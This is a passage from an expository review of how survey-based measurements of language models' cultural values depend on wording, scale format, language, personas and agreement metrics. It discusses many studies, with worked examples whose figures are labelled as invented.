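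People should check paraphrases and translations before they are used, because they can change the question. "Enough time" is close in meaning to "sufficient time", but "plenty of time" means more than that, so a model can rate it lower without being inconsistent.

### Order, labels and direction

In 2023 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to average out this bias, the models' choices looked close to random. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models follow instructions much better.

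*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on whether models prefer a position or a label. In a 2024 study by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, the label mattered more. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly over four letters, one Llama model chose A 35 per cent of the time and D 16 per cent. GPT-3.5 preferred C, so a correction that works for one model can make another worse.

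In 2025, Jens Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine models on WVS questions, varying the wording and answer options across more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine favoured the last option, whereas people reading a list tend to choose an early one. Larger models were generally more consistent, but paraphrasing a question still changed their answers. The last option on item 1 is "of very little or no importance", so this bias would make a model seem to care less about personal time.

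Researchers often test this by reversing the scale, which changes the order and the numbering together. Four versions of the item can separate the two effects. The means below are invented.

| Options listed | Number for "of utmost importance" | Mean importance (5 is highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first | 1 | 4.4 |
| Highest first | 5 | 4.0 |
| Lowest first | 1 | 4.3 |
| Lowest first | 5 | 3.9 |

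Renumbering lowers the mean by 0.4 in either order, and reordering lowers it by 0.1 under either numbering. This model seems to be biased towards small digits. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would find a drop of 0.5 but couldn't tell how much of it came from each change.

The average over the four versions, 4.15, is a better estimate than any one of them, but it can mislead if the gaps between versions aren't reported too. A model that always replies "1" gives the highest importance rating under one numbering and the lowest under the other. Its average is 3, "of moderate importance", even though its reply doesn't depend on the question.

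Reversing the statement is a harder test than reversing the scale. A person who agrees that free evenings matter should disagree that they are a waste of time. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. In people, the correlations between scores on statements worded in opposite directions were between −0.69 and −0.82. In models, they were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

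Questions that ask how important something is rarely have an opposite version, so a model that rates everything highly can appear to have strong values. Researchers can check for this by adding a few things that hardly anyone cares about, such as a reserved parking space, and seeing whether the model rates them low.

### The number of points

To compare scales of different lengths, the researcher converts each answer to a position from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by the number of points minus 1. A 4 on a five-point scale becomes 0.75. The nearest answers on other scales are 8 on a ten-point scale (0.78) and 3 on a four-point scale (0.67). A perfectly steady respondent would therefore shift by up to 0.11 between these scales through rounding alone, so only larger shifts should count as instability.

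*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 518 questions about gender, ten times in each answer format. The formats were scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions, as well as multiple choice and free text. Changing the format changed the results substantially and sometimes reversed rankings.

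In one of their examples, a girl finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because the subject is too hard. Asked who was bad at maths, the largest of the three models chose "undetermined" from a list. In free text it answered "The boy", but it strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy was bad at maths. The study tested small models and used agreement scales, so it is only indirect evidence about importance ratings. It is still a good reason not to compare a model's ratings on a ten-point scale with people's ratings on a four-point one.

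### Noise and signal in twelve models

Nguyen and Ahmad ran the most detailed test of the wording around a question, using the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They measured two kinds of noise for each model and question. Seed noise is the standard deviation of ten answers to the same prompt with different random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws). Wording noise is the standard deviation of the answers across 30 system prompts.

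The 30 prompts combine ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones. The text of the question stayed the same, so the study shows how much the introduction matters but not how much paraphrasing the question would. Every prompt told the model that it was a human being or a person of some kind, so the answers are those of a persona.

Nguyen and Ahmad then divided the noise by what they call the cultural signal, which is the standard deviation of the twelve models' mean answers to the question:

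noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) ÷ spread between models.

Suppose a model's seed noise is 0.2, its wording noise is 0.5 and the spread between models is 0.6. The ratio of total noise to spread is (0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 0.6 = 1.17. When this ratio is above 1, the noise in one answer is larger than the typical difference between models, so we can learn little from one answer about how this model differs from the others.

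Adding the two noises is a cautious choice. If they are independent, their variances add, so the combined noise is √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54. The ratio is then 0.90, and the same model passes. The choice also matters in the real data for GPT-4o-mini on national pride, where the noises were 0.32 and 0.51 and the spread was 0.70. The ratio is 1.18 if the noises are added and 0.86 if their variances are added.

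| Model | Questions with a ratio | Ratio above 1 | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| AceGPT-7B | 9 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Phi3-Mini | 10 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Gemma2-2B | 10 | 5 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 6 | 1.14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 7 | 1.54 |
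| Yi-6B | 10 | 9 | 1.65 |

Across all models and questions, the ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases and above 2 in 14 cases. Ratings were least stable on the questions about abortion and postmaterialism, which had median ratios of 1.38 and 1.18. The only importance rating, which was about God, had a median ratio of 0.95.

Model size doesn't explain the results well. GPT-4o was much noisier than GPT-4o-mini, though they come from the same family and received the same prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the larger model phrases its answers in more varied ways, which their parsing might have recorded as different answers, but they had no evidence to confirm or rule this out.

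Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no seed noise because the researchers ran it at settings meant to remove randomness, so its ratios are minimums. The two GPT models ran at their default temperature while the researchers varied the prompts, so their wording noise already includes some sampling noise, and adding seed noise counts part of it twice.

### What the ratio depends on

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, so it depends on which models are in the panel. In the invented example, suppose two unusual models join the study and the spread rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The first model's ratio falls from 1.17 to 0.78, although its answers are exactly as noisy as before. If the panel consisted of near-identical versions of one company's model, with a spread of 0.2, the ratio would be 3.5. A high ratio can therefore mean that a model is erratic or that the models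 agree, and a low ratio can mean that a few poor models gave strange answers. The spread also need not reflect cultural differences.

It would be better to divide the noise by a difference that matters to the research question. If the aim is to find out which of two countries a model resembles, and the countries' mean ratings are 0.8 apart, the noise should be small compared with 0.8, regardless of which other models are in the study.

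The ratio also describes single answers, while researchers usually report averages. With a wording noise of 0.5, the mean over 30 unrelated wordings would have a standard error of 0.09. The 49 cases are therefore a strong argument against asking once with one prompt, but they don't show that a careful average would be useless.

A single figure can also make a model's ratings seem less stable than they are. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer to 25 of the other 29 prompts than it gave to the first. But the standard deviation across all the prompts was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so the answers were fairly close together, and the first may have been unusual.

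### Tone and refusals

Changing only the tone of the prompts moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. The friendly prompts used phrases like "We'd love to hear what you think". The prompts that Nguyen and Ahmad call combative were merely blunt, with requests for a direct or frank answer. On average, both tones pushed the models towards self-expression and secular values. Tone is therefore a bigger problem than random noise, because a researcher who writes every prompt in the same friendly style cannot average the effect away.

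Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, gave none on national pride. These three cases have no ratio, so there are 117 ratios instead of 120. Counting them as zero variation would have made the refusing models look perfectly stable.

Partial refusals are easier to miss. AceGPT-7B rated the importance of God under only four of the 30 prompts, and those four answers were identical, so its wording noise is zero. When one prompt was repeated with different seeds, the model's five usable answers had a standard deviation of 4.7, nearly the maximum on a ten-point scale. A table of stability scores should show how many answers each score is based on.

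Rewording a question to prevent refusals can add noise. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused to answer the survey's wording. The item then had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they went back to asking how important God is, the ratio fell to 0.95. Tests should therefore always include the survey's own wording.

### Language and earlier conversation

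*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 items from the VSM and the WVS in eleven languages, running each prompt twelve times. Overall, 87 per cent of replies matched the most common reply to the same prompt, ranging from 76 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 94 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

Changing the language had a large effect on item 1, which asks about personal time. Variation, measured as the standard deviation of the country means divided by their average, was 0.19 when only the language changed and 0.17 when the prompt stayed in English but named a nationality. Over all 24 VSM items, language produced more variation (0.21) than nationality did (0.15). A different rating for personal time in Turkish is not, by itself, evidence that a model has picked up Turkish values.

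The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean depends on the direction of the scale. With a standard deviation of 0.38 and a mean of 2, the ratio is 0.19. Reversing the scale's numbering changes the mean to 4 and the ratio to 0.095, even though the answers are the same. Reporting the standard deviation in scale points is safer.

Translation accounts for some of the variation between languages. The German version of the WVS item on casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model that rates these differently may be responding to the difference in meaning. To separate the effect of language from that of translation, a researcher can ask someone who hasn't seen the original to translate the German version back into English, and then give the model that version as well.

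Without a persona, some models also switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 rated leisure time either 1 (very important) or 4 (not at all important), and its explanation for the 4 was that an AI needs no leisure. The mean of these ratings would not represent either kind of answer. GPT-4's rate of usable answers ranged from 36 per cent in Persian to 92 per cent in Japanese.

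In 2024, Grgur Kovač and colleagues tested how earlier conversation affects a model's ratings. They gave the PVQ to 21 models after simulated conversations on different topics and checked two kinds of stability. The first is whether a respondent's own values stay in the same order, for instance whether security still comes before pleasure after a change of topic. The second is whether respondents stay in the same order on one value, such as which of several personas cares most about security. The Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi. When the models played personas, the order of the personas was not very stable, and it became less so as the conversations grew longer. For comparison, Didenko and colleagues quote correlations for the order of real people of 0.57 between ages 10 and 12 and 0.66 between ages 20 and 28.

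Ariba Khan and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in 2025 after testing five leading models. How close a model appeared to a culture changed with how the questions were presented, closeness on some topics did not predict closeness on others, and prompts that named a culture had erratic effects. Khan and colleagues treat instability as one phenomenon, so their study is less useful than Nguyen and Ahmad's for deciding what to fix.

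### When the ranking holds but the level moves

Didenko and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They had 20 models choose between two defensible courses of action in each of 224 scenarios, rather than rate anything. A model's score was the share of its choices that were secular instead of sacred, or emancipative instead of obedient. The researchers varied the theme of the scenario and the model's role (adviser, agent, someone choosing on a person's behalf, or judge of another's behaviour). For eleven models they also varied the language and the temperature.

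The scores changed a great deal between conditions, averaging 0.57 across the models when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else. The models' ranking changed less. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under different conditions.

| What changed | Models | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
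| Language (English or Russian) | 11 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 20 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | 20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Each theme and role had its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not have reached 1. Didenko and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable figures for roles were 0.80 and 0.56. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-lite ranged from 4th to 19th on one axis, and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the other.

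Part of this stability may come from the order of the options. A simple check of the wording could identify the option that raised the score in 141 scenarios. That option came second in 129 of them, and the main test never swapped the order. A model that always picked the second option would therefore score high in every role and language, and its rank would look stable. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its details have been lost. The researchers plan to repeat the test with the options swapped.

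They also didn't reword the scenarios, and paraphrasing can change how models rank. They cite a study of ordinary benchmark tasks by Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, in which 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrased prompts that produced negatively correlated rankings of the models.

A stable ranking of models supports only comparisons between them. If renumbering the options lowers every model's rating of personal time by 0.4, a company can still find out which of five models rates it highest, but it cannot conclude that this model finds personal time very important or that its rating matches the Dutch average. Both claims depend on the ratings themselves, which change with the numbering.

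### What to vary first

Balancing the direction of the scale should come first, because it requires no extra answers. A researcher who planned to collect 100 answers to item 1 can collect 25 under each of the four combinations of order and numbering. The effects of order and numbering then largely cancel in the mean, and comparing the four sets of answers shows how large those effects were.

Varying the wording comes next. This includes changing the introduction, which is easier than writing faithful paraphrases of the item. Repeated sampling comes last. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) drew 500 answers per question from a small model. If those answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, the sampling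 error would be 0.04, far below the 0.3 assumed earlier for a change of wording.

A pilot could use 480 of the 2,400 requests budgeted in the previous section, asking each of the 24 items once for every combination of five wordings and the four versions of the scale. The estimated effect of renumbering would have a standard error of 0.36 for a single item, too large to be useful, but 0.07 averaged over all 24 items, small enough to detect a general leaning towards small or large digits. The other 1,920 requests would allow 20 further wordings of each item in all four versions. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, the standard error of an item's mean would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 with the same total number of requests.

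Researchers can leave testing the effects of language and earlier conversation until later, unless their conclusion depends on them. For example, if a careers chatbot serves users in three languages, and most of them ask about jobs in the middle of long conversations, its developer should test the effects of language and earlier conversation before testing a friendlier tone.

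## Comparing a model's ratings with human populations

After averaging out the effects of numbering and wording, a researcher can ask whose ratings a model's answers resemble. The answer depends on how agreement is measured, because a model can match a population's average answer without matching how much people differ or which of their answers tend to go together.

### Four measures of agreement

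Suppose 40 per cent of a country's people answer 1 to an item, 30 per cent answer 2, 20 per cent answer 3 and 10 per cent answer 4. Their mean is 2.0. The difference in means between these people and a model that always answers 2 is zero, even though 70 per cent of them gave a different answer.

The Wasserstein distance measures this difference. It is the smallest average distance answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Here the 40% of people at 1 and the 20% at 3 would move one point each, and the 10% at 4 would move two, for an average of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 scale points. Like a mean, this calculation assumes equal steps between the options.

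Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions option by option. The researcher divides the model's share for each option by the people's share, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the model's shares as weights. For the model that always answers 2, the result is ln(1/0.3) = 1.20. Swapping the two distributions would make the divergence infinite, because the model never gives three of the answers that people give. Researchers therefore have to state which direction they used. KL divergence also ignores the order of the options, so it doesn't reflect how close the model's answers are to people's on the scale.

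The table applies these three measures to three very simple models.

| The model's answers | Difference of means | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| Always 1 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| All four equally often | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The first model is closest to the human population by difference of means, but the third, whose answers are effectively random, is closest by the other two measures. Researchers should report what random answers would score, because a model with no consistent answer can seem fairly close to human ratings.

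All three measures treat each item separately. Suppose half the people in a country call leisure very important and reject the idea that work should always come first, while the other half say the opposite on both items. A model that chose each answer by a separate coin toss would match both distributions. But in a quarter of its conversations it would call leisure very important and also put work first, which nobody in that country does. Comparing the correlations between items would reveal the problem, because the two answers are perfectly correlated among the people and uncorrelated in the model.

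### A close average with the wrong pattern

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* used averages, KL divergence and correlations between items to compare the same model answers with human data. It asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters its 143 adapted WVS questions in English, German and Czech. The human answers came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. Each model answered either directly or after reasoning, and the study used both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.7.

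To compare averages, the study rescaled every answer to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared gap between model and population over all questions. Between countries, this measure ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). To compare correlations, the study correlated the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for a country and across conversations for a model. It then reduced the difference between two such sets of correlations to one number. That number has no natural unit, so the distances between countries serve as reference points. They ranged from 0.64 (Germany and China) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran).

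These are the results for English prompts and the American population:

| Model | Format | Squared gap, greedy | Squared gap, sampled | KL, sampled | Correlation distance, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Direct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Reasoned | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Direct | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | Reasoned | 0.188 | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
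| EuroLLM | Direct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Reasoned | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Direct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reasoned | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Mistral came closest to the American averages when it reasoned first and the study sampled its answers. The squared gap was 0.022, or about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, which is the same as the gap between Britain and Czechia. But Mistral's correlation distance from the Americans was 1.62, much larger than the distance between any two of the countries. Its answers were too strongly correlated, scoring 2.80 on the study's measure of overall correlation strength, compared with 1.66 for Americans. If the study measures distance and strength on the same scale, a model whose answers were completely uncorrelated would be at most 1.66 from the Americans, so Mistral matched their correlations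 hardly better than that model would.

One possible reason for the overly tight correlations is that each conversation contained the whole questionnaire, so the models could adapt later answers to earlier ones. But Llama's direct answers had weaker correlations (0.90) than those of any of the six countries. Over all languages and countries, a smaller squared gap in averages tended to go with a larger correlation distance for Mistral (−0.66) and Llama (−0.37), but with a smaller one for EuroLLM (0.28) and Qwen (0.12). Agreement on averages is therefore probably a poor guide to agreement on structure.

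The decoding method had a large effect. Greedy decoding gave a larger squared gap than sampling in all eight rows, and a larger KL divergence in seven. This may be partly because a single answer has to be a whole number, while people's averages usually fall between two options. Reasoning moved the sampled averages closer to Americans' for three models but further away for EuroLLM.

The study recommends reasoning and sampling, partly because this combination agreed best with the survey data. That is a weak reason, since choosing the format that agrees best tends to overstate the agreement. The study's other reason, that people mostly use chatbots for longer texts, is better.

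### Which populations models resemble

Tao and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of placing language models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, they asked five GPT models the map's ten questions in English and instructed them to answer as an average human being. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

Later studies also found a Western lean, but differ on its direction. *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared ten models with people in eleven countries and found a bias towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt. People in those four countries answer much like one another, so this is weak evidence for a lean towards any one of them. The models from China and France showed much the same pattern as the American ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with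 Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 among the countries of Catholic Europe when the model answered as a typical human.

The two VSM studies from December 2025 instead added up the gaps between a model's scores and a country's published scores over the six indices. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, five of eight models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 points away, or about 9 points per index, while Claude Opus 4 was 114 points away. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Mistral Large was closest to Japan, but the gap of 179 points is too large for the match to mean much.

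These distances depend on the constants that researchers add to the indices. The study chose constants that put the midpoint of the models' own scores at 50, so the constants depend on which models and prompts it included. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, by the same researchers, used different constants and fewer answers, and put DeepSeek-V3 69 points from the United States, compared with 98 in the larger study.

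Even the country closest to a model's answers can also be very different from the model. When EuroLLM reasoned in English before answering, its sampled answers were closer to Iran's averages than to those of the other five countries, although its developers built it for European languages. But the squared gap was 0.091, larger than that between any two of the countries, so describing the model as "most similar to Iran" would be correct but misleading.

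The largest study of this kind found that most models' values are far from those of every country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 WVS respondents by converting both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They used a version of the Wasserstein distance that adds the squared gap between two groups' means to a term for differences in spread. The greatest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. On average, the gap between means accounted for 92 per cent of the squared distance.

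The models answered in 625 invented scenarios, which varied economic conditions, social norms, community risk and hierarchy, while the human respondents answered an ordinary survey. The scenarios may have moved the models' means, so this finding also needs some caution. Still, the study is a good reason to report a model's distance from its nearest country, and the distances between countries, along with the nearest country's name.

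### Naming a country, or using its language

A prompt that names a country usually moves a model's answers towards that country's, but often not very far. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, naming the country reduced the average gap between models and populations from 28 points to 25, across eight models, six countries and six indices. The gap to China and Japan shrank the most, while the gap to Iran grew slightly. When the models answered as an average person from France, their total distance from France increased, and all eight were closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was then 209 points from France and 60 from the United States.

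Comparing a model's scores under two prompts avoids the problem of the constant. Hofstede's individualism score for the United States is 71 points higher than his score for China. When the models answered as Chinese people rather than as Americans, GPT-5's score was 89 points lower, DeepSeek-V3.1's 62 points lower and Claude Opus 4's 28 points lower. Only Mistral Large's score rose, by 3 points. Most of these models therefore reproduced the direction of the difference, but not its size.

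*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* separated the effect of naming a country from the effect of the prompt's language. The table shows the gap on each index, averaged over the paper's six models. In the last two rows, the prompt names the column's country.

| Prompt | Gap to China | Gap to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 37.5 | 18.2 |
| Chinese, no country | 31.8 | 24.1 |
| English, country named | 26.3 | 19.0 |
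| Chinese, country named | 29.4 | 23.8 |

Switching the prompt to Chinese moved the answers about 6 points towards China's and 6 points away from those of the United States. Naming China in an English prompt brought the answers closer to China's than either switching to Chinese or naming China in a Chinese prompt. Even then, they were further from China's answers than they were from those of the United States when no country was named.

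*LLMs and Cultural Values* found the same order by correlating each model's scores for the study's eleven countries with the published scores, a measure that doesn't depend on constants. For individualism, the average correlation over ten models was 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.59 when the prompt used the local language and named the nationality, and 0.78 when it named the nationality in English. For masculinity, the figures were −0.07, 0.06 and 0.37. Individualism is probably the best known of Hofstede's dimensions, so the models may have learned the countries' reputations for it from English texts.

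A country's reputation can also lead a model to exaggerate. When English prompts named a nationality, the models overstated how much ratings of leisure time differ between the eleven countries. The standard deviation of the countries' average ratings was 14 per cent of the mean for people and 22 per cent for the models. The models understated the much larger differences over whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the figure was 59 per cent for people and 29 per cent for the models. Their free-text remarks could be even cruder. Asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories.

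Newer models have the same difficulty. Abels and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families on ten countries, nine of them from the outer edge of the cultural map. Gemma's answers for each country consistently fell short of that country's actual position on the map.

They had more success with personas based on values. They turned each real respondent's answers to the map questions into a short description, then had the models answer other WVS questions as that person. For most pairs of model and country, this predicted the country's average answers better than naming the country or describing people's age and education did. Predictions improved most for countries that the models otherwise represented poorly, such as Ghana. Because the method needs survey answers from the country it simulates, it can extend existing data to new questions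 but can't replace surveying a population that nobody has interviewed.

### Too little variety

Models' answers also vary much less than people's, and personas only partly solved this problem. Abels and colleagues measured variety as the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance possible on the scale. Answers varied more with value personas than with country prompts, but still much less than people's answers. Zhang and colleagues, who did not use personas, found that the answers of 11 of the 21 models they examined most closely varied less than those of people within any single country.

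Raising the temperature adds variety to a model's ratings but can also pull their mean towards the middle of the scale. To correct for this, Abels and colleagues then multiply each option's probability by a factor that rises or falls steadily along the scale, choosing the factor that restores the original mean.

Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 15, 72, 11 and 2 per cent. Its mean is then 2.0, the same as the mean for the people in the first example.

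| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Model (%) | 15 | 72 | 11 | 2 | 2.0 |
| At temperature 3 (%) | 24 | 41 | 22 | 12 | 2.2 |
| With the mean restored (%) | 33 | 42 | 17 | 8 | 2.0 |

The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.50 to 0.15. In the real study, the researchers chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions. The corrected distributions matched the human ones much more closely.

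This correction is useful for forecasting survey results. But the extra variety comes from a formula fitted to human data, so it is not evidence that the model represents disagreement. The correction also treats each question separately, so it does not fix any errors in how answers to different questions relate to each other. It has no effect when a model gives one option a probability of 100 per cent.

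### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, on which neighbouring values should be compatible and opposite ones should conflict. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models from 2023 and 2024 produce this structure. They gave each model the 57 items of the PVQ-RR in one conversation, 300 times for each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. They compared the models' answers with those of Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents from 49 cultural groups.

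The researchers correlated the nineteen values across the 300 conversations and used multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They then rotated each model's map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so a sum of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | Misfit to the human circle, lowest to highest |
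|---|---|
| The questionnaire's instructions only | 0.42–0.92 |
| A random age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| A short persona that the model wrote | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

With the plain instructions, the models did not reproduce the circle. This is unsurprising, because correlations in people's ratings come from differences between people, and the 300 conversations with these instructions differed only through random sampling and small changes such as the gender used in the items.

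The last prompt, which the researchers call a value anchor, told the model to answer as a person with one particular value. This prompt gave the best fit in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature, tied for the best in one and came a close second in the other. The models rated the named value highest, the values next to it on the circle nearly as high, and values further round progressively lower.

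Rozen and colleagues take this as a sign that models implicitly understand how human values relate. The prompt named only one value, so the models had to supply the rest. But Schwartz's theory is widely published, and a model could follow the circle because its training data described it. The researchers also used all nineteen values as anchors, which spread the simulated people evenly around the circle, whereas in a real population far more people put kindness first than power over others. The result therefore shows that models can infer a plausible set of values from one of them, but not that they can reproduce how common different priorities are in a population.

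The models matched the usual human order of values more easily than the structure. With most prompts, their average ranking of the nineteen values was close to the human one, with rank correlations often above 0.8. The clearest exception was GPT-4 with the plain instructions. It ranked obeying rules first and caring for the people close to you 18th, while people rank them 16th and first, respectively.

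### When people within a country disagree

All these comparisons treat a country as a single respondent, or at least as a single distribution. If half of a country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 4, their mean is 2.5. A model that alternates between 2 and 3 has the same mean, even though nobody in the country gives either answer.

Disagreement within countries is also large. Zhang and colleagues sorted World Values Survey respondents into five types. The largest type made up 37 per cent of respondents and the smallest about 10 per cent. Countries differed mainly in the proportions of these types. If so, a model aligned with Japan would have to reproduce Japan's mixture of types, which no single set of ratings could do.

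A model's answers can also be close to a country's average but far from those of some people there. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a study of American opinion polls in which Santurkar and colleagues found that nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers least well. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group generally helped only a little.

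The kind of agreement that matters depends on what the model is for. The next table uses the shares from the first example to show how three models would compare with a person picked at random from the country.

| The model's answers | Chance of giving the person's own answer (%) | Average gap in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Always 2 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Drawn in the same proportions as people's | 30 | 1.08 |

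The third model has a Wasserstein distance of zero, so a researcher who wants to simulate a survey should prefer it. But it is the worst of the three on average for someone who asks it a single question, because its answer differs from that person's by an average of 1.08 points, the same as between two people picked at random from this country. One user would get the answer that personal time matters enormously and the next that it hardly matters, for reasons unrelated to either of them. A careers chatbot would do better than all three models by asking its users how important personal time is to them.

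## Whether ratings predict choices and conduct

A language model can rate personal time as of utmost importance and still advise a tired user to accept weekend shifts. The developer of a careers chatbot would care more about the advice than the rating. Psychologists have long studied how well people's ratings predict what they do, and their findings show how strong a link to expect.

### The link in people

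To test whether ratings predict conduct, researchers usually list behaviours that should express each value, such as doing risky things for the thrill of it (stimulation) or celebrating religious holidays (tradition). People rate the values and report how often they did these things over several months or a year.

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues) describes the links found in earlier research as usually weak to moderate, which by convention means correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, ratings account for 9 per cent of the variation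 in a behaviour.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values predict behaviour better than others. Suppose half of a population values excitement highly, and 60 per cent of them did something risky last year, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The correlation between valuing excitement and taking a risk is 0.30. Now suppose half values kindness highly, and 98 per cent of them visited a sick parent, compared with 92 per cent of the rest. The correlation is only 0.14, because nearly everyone visits a sick parent, whatever their values.

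A rating can also correlate weakly with conduct because a study looks at only one act. Someone who values kindness is not always kind. If twenty kind acts each correlate at 0.2 with the rating and at 0.1 with one another, the total number of kind acts correlates with the rating at 0.53. A fair test of a rating therefore covers many situations.

Some acts reveal little about a person's values because people do them for opposite reasons. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work on such "value-ambivalent" behaviours. For example, the two men in the section on wording both want free evenings, one for achievement and the other for benevolence. If the two motives were equally common, leaving work at five would correlate with neither value.

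The link is also stronger among people who rate a value highly, as Lee's team proposed. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found that, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults, highly important values still correlated more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. The difference between a 4 and a 5 for personal time may therefore better predict how someone spends their evenings than the difference between a 2 and a 3.

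In most of this research, people report their own behaviour, so someone who tends to give high ratings and to answer "often" will seem more consistent than she is. Skimina and colleagues reduced the problem of faulty memory by asking 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important nine values were to them while doing it. They found sensible links between values and activities in the 9,416 reports. But they measured how much a value mattered during an activity, which is different from how highly someone rates it in general. Sagiv and Roccas (2021), in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, group the ways general values lead to action under three headings. The value has to come to mind (accessibility), the person has to see the situation as involving it (interpretation), and she then has to act accordingly (control).

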